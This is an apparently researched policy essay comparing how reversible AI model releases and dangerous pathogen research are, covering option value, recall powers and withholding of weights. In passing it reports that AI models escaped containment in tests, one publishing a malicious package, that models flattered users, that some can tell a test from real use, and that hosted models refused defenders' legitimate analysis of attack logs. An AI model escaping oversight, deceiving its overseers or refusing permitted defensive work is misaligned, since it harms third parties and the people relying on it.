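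A model distilled from another model's answers learns mainly what its developer asked about, and the developer needs a fairly capable model to start from. The original model's developer can also hinder distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or shortening the model's explanations. If that developer later deletes the model, competitors can no longer copy it, but they keep the answers they saved and the models they trained on them. Those models may also lack the original's safeguards, because competitors can choose which answers to train on.

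Deleting a model can therefore achieve more if the developer finds the dangerous ability before release rather than after. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before it had any paying customers, so outsiders had no ordinary way to distill it.

### The delay that deletion buys

Deleting a dangerous model mainly delays public access to its abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the model is when it is deleted. Suppose a model is four months ahead of anything the public can download, and its developer takes three months to discover that it is dangerous. Deleting it then keeps that level of ability from the public for about one more month. If the developer had found the danger and deleted the model on the first day, the delay would have been four months. Deleting a model that was no better than its rivals at the dangerous task would cause no delay. Anthropic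 made a similar argument about the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Even a short delay can help if people use it well. In four months, a software company could fix many of the flaws that a model might help attackers find. Four months is too short to do much about a danger that takes years to defend against, such as a new kind of pathogen, but health agencies could at least begin work on vaccines and tests.

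Deletion can have a more lasting effect when a model's danger comes from a fault in its behavior rather than from its abilities. Other developers will probably build models as capable as the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users in April 2025, but they have no reason to reproduce the flattery. They might still do so by accident if they use similar training.

### Damage that remains after the model is gone

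Software released by a model can keep working after the model is deleted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, during a misconfigured security test, and that the package had run on 15 systems. Deleting Mythos would not have stopped the package, because it did not need the model to run.

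People can clean up much of the damage from a package like this. The library can take it down, and the owners of affected machines can erase them and reinstall clean software. They should also replace any passwords or keys the program could have read. This is feasible with 15 known systems, but much harder if others have copied the package or installed it without leaving a record.

How long other effects last depends on what the model found or revealed. A software vulnerability stops being useful to attackers once the maker fixes it and users install the fix. Passwords that a model read during an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face become worthless when their owners change them. But patients cannot change their medical histories, so a leak of medical records is permanent. Instructions for making a weapon can remain useful for decades, and whoever received them no longer needs the model.

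Pathogens leave permanent damage too. Smallpox destroyed large joints in about 2 percent of the unvaccinated children it infected, according to Lane, and blinded others. Survivors still had these injuries after eradication, although it protected later generations.

### Which hazard is easier to re-create

Re-creating a leading AI model takes far more money and equipment than re-creating a virus. The horsepox work cost $100,000, according to a headline in *Science*, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training also requires a data center large enough for governments to notice, whereas virologists can work in an ordinary-looking building. A government trying to prevent re-creation can therefore monitor AI models more easily than viruses, at least at first.

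The advantage may not last. Noyce and Evans report that the price of synthetic genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. Even the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress is faster, at threefold a year. The trends are not strictly comparable, because cheaper training removes one of the main obstacles to building an AI model, whereas making a virus still takes skill that cheaper DNA does not provide.

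Skill also matters less once someone publishes an equivalent model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights needs only a computer that can run them, whereas someone who downloads a virus's genetic sequence still has to do difficult laboratory work to produce anything that can infect people.

The fields differ most in how many people want to re-create the hazard. Smallpox has no commercial use, possessing it is a crime in some countries, and an epidemic might badly harm an attacker's own country. Nearly nine years after the horsepox paper, there is no public evidence that anyone has re-created smallpox. Many companies, however, are trying to match the best AI models for commercial reasons, and some will reproduce a deleted model's dangerous abilities without intending to. Destroying a virus may therefore prevent its return for longer than deleting a model does, even though the virus would be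 much cheaper to re-create.

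## How much should the chance of recall count when deciding what to allow?

A chance of undoing a release is valuable even when it is far from certain, because people can act now and correct mistakes once they know more. Economists' method for valuing this chance suggests that a moderate chance of recall can justify a release whose possible harm is limited and brief, but that recall must be nearly certain if the harm could last for decades.

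### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea comes from decisions about wild land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot get the wild valley back after damming it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when people may later learn more about what the valley is worth, even a government that is indifferent to risk should count an extra benefit of waiting. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

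The OECD credits both papers with the concept of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model, and only the next two years matter. A harmless model would provide 1 unit of benefit each year, while a harmful one would do 6 units of damage each year. The developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the model is harmless, so each year of release is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 units on average.

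| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no possibility of recall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Release with certain recall after a year if harmful | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Wait a year for tests that reveal the truth | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An irrevocable release has positive expected value, but waiting is better because the developer can then withhold the model if it is harmful. If recall is certain, releasing now is better still, because the developer also gets the first year's benefits.

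If recall succeeds with probability *r*, release is worth 0.6 + 0.6*r*, which is more than the 0.9 from waiting only if *r* is above 0.5. To recall a harmful model, somebody has to notice the harm and act before copies get out of reach. If the chance of noticing is 80 percent and the chance that copies escape first is 40 percent, *r* is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Release is then worth 0.888, slightly less than waiting. If the chance of noticing rose to 90 percent, release would be worth more than waiting.

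In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes two measures that economists use for the advantage of waiting. For a developer that has already decided to wait, the tests raise the value of the second year from 0.3 to 0.9, so the quasi-option value is 0.6. But the developer also loses 0.3 in the first year by waiting. The net advantage over an irrevocable release is therefore only 0.3, which is the Dixit–Pindyck option value. Quoting 0.6 as the benefit of a delay exaggerates the case for it.

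### How the answer changes with the tests and the harm

The most doubtful assumption is that a year of tests reveals whether a model is harmful. Suppose instead that tests catch a harmful model with probability *t* and never reject a harmless one. Waiting is then worth 0.3 + 0.6*t*, which is better than release only if *t* exceeds *r* by more than 0.5. If recall is impossible (*r* = 0), tests that catch 60 percent of harmful models justify the delay. If *r* is 0.48, the tests have to catch more than 98 percent, which is a demanding standard when some models can distinguish a test from real use.

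So the chance of recall counts for more when tests are poor, because use may reveal faults that the tests missed. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery this way. But this argument supports release only if people can survive the first year of harm, which a recall can't undo. The next table assumes perfect tests, as in the original example, and varies the damage.

| Yearly damage from a harmful model | Chance of recall needed for release to beat waiting |
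|---|---|
| 4.5 | Any chance above zero |
| 5 | More than 20% |
| 6 | More than 50% |
| 8 | More than 88% |
| 9 or more | No chance is high enough |

The two-year limit also understates the importance of recall for a lasting hazard. Suppose the damage is again 6 a year, but the model stays in use for *N* years after the first. Immediate release still gains only one extra year of benefits, while a failed recall causes damage in all *N* years. Release beats waiting only if the chance of recall, *r*, is greater than 1 − 1/(2*N*). That threshold is 90 percent for five further years and 95 percent for ten. For a hazard like the influenza strain that returned in 1977 and circulated for about 32 years, it is about 98 percent.

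These formulas weight future years the same as the present and assume constant damage. Damage from a model that finds software flaws might shrink as companies fix the flaws, so a lower chance of recall could be acceptable. Instructions for making a weapon may stay useful for much longer.

The formulas also treat *r* as independent of the harm, which is probably too optimistic. The people most eager to keep a dangerous model are those who want to misuse it, so *r* may be lowest when recall matters most. In the example, the developer also bears all the damage. A real developer collects much of the benefit while other people bear much of the damage, so it will be tempted to overestimate its chance of recall.

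A developer can also release a model partially. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop land gradually. In the example, suppose the developer offers the model to a fifth of its users for a year through its own servers, and this reveals the truth. If benefits and damage both shrink to a fifth, the first year is worth 0.06 and the total is 0.96, slightly better than waiting. However, damage may not shrink in proportion to the number of users, since a single user could cause a catastrophe.

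### Irreversibility in US gain-of-function policy

The US government used a delay of this kind in October 2014. HHS, the federal health department, said that while the government assessed risks and benefits, agencies would stop releasing money for experiments expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* cites concern that altered pathogens could escape from laboratories, and says the pause was to last until the government had a new policy.

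The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS began reviewing such experiments case by case. The review guidance made irreversibility part of the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen, which had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease. A May 2024 policy kept the idea of uncontrollable spread. Under both policies, an agency could still approve a dangerous experiment if it judged the benefits and precautions sufficient.

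In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for stricter rules. At the signing, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jay Bhattacharya, said that such research might cause a pandemic through an accidental leak, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The deadlines for the new rules passed without a policy.

The rules finally appeared on July 20, 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have "significant negative societal consequences," such as uncontrolled spread that harms public health. The seven ways include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines, and re-creating an eradicated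 or extinct one. The last appears to cover another project like reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, if its consequences could be serious enough.

Under the policy, being able to contain an accident does not count in a researcher's favor. A scientist whose work might produce a dangerous agent has to submit a risk mitigation plan to an independent review body, but the plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce the agent. Better filters or a vaccine stockpile cannot make a prohibited experiment eligible. If researchers discover that their work may fall under the prohibition, they have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report it.

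In the example's terms, the policy treats *r* as zero for the most dangerous experiments. That is defensible for a virus that could spread for decades, because the chance of containment would have to be very high, and nobody can reliably measure that chance for a virus that does not yet exist. The policy also covers risks that have little to do with reversibility, such as damage to farm exports.

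Critics answer that a ban can also do lasting harm. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the limits could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. If a banned experiment would have led to a vaccine, deaths in a natural pandemic before anyone develops that vaccine are also irreversible. The OECD makes the general point that a policy's costs and benefits can both be irreversible. But this argument supports limiting a ban to experiments whose results are unlikely to be useful enough in time, and virologists have disagreed since 2012 about which experiments those are.

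The policy is less strict about information, which is at least as hard to recall as a virus. It suggests that journals consider extra review of sensitive papers but does not require it. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI in this field without banning its use in hazardous projects. The prohibition applies once somebody proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory, and by then the file may already be on other people's computers.

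The prohibition also applies only to federally funded research. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research in the United States, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) still highlighted this limit in its November summary. Laboratories that receive any federal funding for the life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight.

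The new system was not fully in place by early December 2026. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-January 2027 to finish their implementation guidance, none of which seems to have appeared. The 2025 suspension continues until the review body and the guidance both exist. In November, Homeland Security Newswire listed a *Science* article about new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, meant to deter bioterrorism.

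### Powers to withdraw or recall an AI model

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

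Shutting down a hosted model that businesses already use could therefore count as a recall in European law, even though the businesses never had a copy. The law defines a recall partly by its aim, so a company that asked every known customer to delete a file would have carried out a recall even if few replied. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home for fun is not a deployer under that law.

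Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this power. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. This protects companies from hasty orders but could delay action in an emergency.

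Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer close a hosted service or a download page in Europe. It is less clear what recalling a bare weights file would require, because the Act defines recall for AI systems, while Article 93 applies to models. In any case, the Commission's request goes to the provider, which cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. National authorities can use separate powers against a business that deploys a risky AI system, but they have to know that the business is using it.

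US export controls can take effect much faster, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. They also apply inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig explains that an American company may make a "deemed export" if it lets a foreign employee use a controlled model, even through software that sends requests to it. The government can therefore act against customers and business partners as well as the developer.

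That reach is most useful while few people have the weights. A company that held a controlled copy could face penalties for passing it on, if investigators found out. But US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain, so they mostly stop applying once somebody lawfully publishes the weights. Officials could still prosecute anyone who published controlled weights illegally.

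National borders limit every government's power to restrict or recall AI models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that US controls on AI chips may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China imposes content and security duties on companies that offer AI services to its public, but these rules give it no power to recall copies held abroad.

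Governments do not always want a model to be easy to withdraw. According to Commey, the US government used a June 2026 national security memorandum to tell agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the AI systems the agencies use for their missions. The government was trying to protect itself from sudden withdrawals in the same month that it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable. The two aims are compatible if only a few trusted agencies hold such systems, but the developer cannot switch off any copy protected in this way.

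### Lighter review for contained AI experiments

Researchers who build a small deceptive model to study it can reasonably argue that they should face lighter review than virologists who enhance influenza. The model cannot infect anyone, does nothing when its computer is off, and may be of little use to a criminal. If the researchers discover a danger, they can stop the experiment and keep the weights offline. Heavy review would also delay their findings, and much of the value of caution comes from what people learn in the meantime.

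The regulation of biology research offers some support for adjusting review to the risk. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments, and scientists voluntarily paused while they worked out precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California (The New Atlantis). The NIH issued its first guidelines a few years later. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with rules that would cover all biohazards but drop unnecessary requirements for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

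The argument is weaker for experiments on the most capable models. Before OpenAI's July 2026 test, a reviewer who trusted its sandboxes would have wrongly assumed that the test could not affect outsiders such as Hugging Face. An experiment's results can also be irreversible, for example if researchers publish a method for removing safeguards.

Reviewers need to estimate both the chance of an escape and the chance of reversing it. Suppose a pathogen experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, and health workers would fail to contain one escape in five. In an AI test, the model has a 1 in 50 chance of getting onto the internet, but the developer would fail to stop only one escape in 100. Both then have a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape that nobody can stop. The AI test has a much higher chance of temporary harm, which reviewers should also count.

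Lighter review seems right for small models that have no internet access and no unusual ability to cause harm. A proposal should not qualify for it just by calling a model "contained". Reviewers could ask the researchers to show how they would detect an escape, who could stop the computers and how quickly, and how many people could copy the weights.

### Barnett's case for acting early

An irreversible step can come before the release of a model's weights. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI, and classifies them by how hard they would be to reverse.

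| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Sabotage of chip monitoring, political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to allow inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | Spread of AI chips that governments cannot track, training across many small sites, society's dependence on AI |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods, development of a catastrophically dangerous model, release of such a model |

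Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe, can substantially help to develop a model that can, or could be modified to do either. He puts even unreleased models of this kind in the last group because he thinks nobody can verify their deletion. If he is right, governments would have to decide whether to allow such a model before it is trained, rather than wait until someone proposes to release it.

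Barnett also thinks nobody can tell when a particular step will become the point of no return. Before training a model, researchers do not know exactly what it will be able to do. They also do not know how many untracked chips would make restraint impossible. Clear evidence may come too late. He therefore wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and require companies to report their models' abilities and incidents. He says these steps would cost relatively little and would not halt AI development, but would let governments restrain it later if they had to.

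The advice can make sense even if governments have no idea when the threshold will come. Suppose it is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and the measures work only if they start before it. Waiting one year saves a year's cost but carries a 10 percent chance of losing the option of restraint. Acting now is worthwhile if that option is worth more than ten times the yearly cost of the measures.

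The value of the option is hard to estimate. It is worth little if governments would never agree to use it, or if advanced AI turns out to be safe. The measures may also have larger drawbacks than Barnett suggests. He would restrict small buyers from purchasing chips directly and steer them toward renting computing power from cloud companies, which would make it harder for a hospital to run its own model. A monitoring system might also outlast the danger it was meant to address, since agencies rarely give up powers willingly.

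Early action is easier to justify for measures that produce information and that governments can later drop. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, would help officials learn whether they needed stronger restrictions, and a government could repeal it without much lasting damage. The case is less clear for restrictions on research or on who may own advanced chips, which could cause people to abandon projects or move abroad.

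### Whom does withholding the weights delay?

Keeping an AI model's weights private preserves the chance to withdraw it, but delays people who would use it to protect themselves. Commey built a mathematical model to compare these effects. It distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who may steal an AI model or find a substitute, from opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is easy to get. It also includes a large, scattered group of defenders, such as open-source software maintainers.

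If members of a group find a substitute at a constant rate *λ*, the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). This is the share that would gain something from an open release at that point. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack one, so withholding the weights would delay a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also delay nearly all the opportunistic attackers, so the comparison alone does not show that release is better.

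Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July intrusion. Commercial hosted models refused to analyze its records because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to help examine more than 17,000 recorded events. This case shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how often they do or whether Hugging Face could have obtained an exemption.

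The model compares four policies for a developer: keeping control of access, releasing the weights with safeguards, releasing them with minimal restrictions, and giving the AI model to selected defenders first and publishing it later. Open release carries a one-time penalty for irreversibility.

| Policy | Welfare in Commey's baseline |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release after 1.72 years | −1.067 |
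| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The units have no everyday meaning, and only the differences between policies matter. The penalty for releasing the weights with safeguards is 0.38. If it were below about 0.28, immediate release with safeguards would score higher than the 1.72-year head start, because that delay helps mainly by postponing the irreversible step. Controlled access would score higher than immediate release with safeguards only if the penalty were above about 0.73, nearly twice the baseline. So publishing the weights eventually can still be the best policy in a model that includes a serious penalty for irreversibility.

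But Commey chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. When he varied 13 of them over a moderate range, controlled access was best in 18 percent of the combinations, compared with 8 percent for a narrower range and 32 percent for a wider one. The ranking depended at least as much on the benefits assumed for each policy as on how fast attackers found substitutes. The penalty is also an average, so it could understate a small chance of an extreme catastrophe unless somebody deliberately included that chance.

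A head start helps defenders only if they act during it. Under Commey's baseline figures, defenders have about a 72 percent chance of putting protection in place before the public release and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11 percent of the time. Actual gaps between announcing a model and publishing its weights vary widely. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, while Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. An obvious fault may surface in eleven days, but most organizations could not deploy a new defense in that time.

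Commey wants developers to measure these delays before claiming that withholding a model gains time or that releasing it helps defenders. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap roughly indicates when a substitute becomes available, but not how long a criminal group would need to attack someone with it or a small hospital would need to turn it into working protection.
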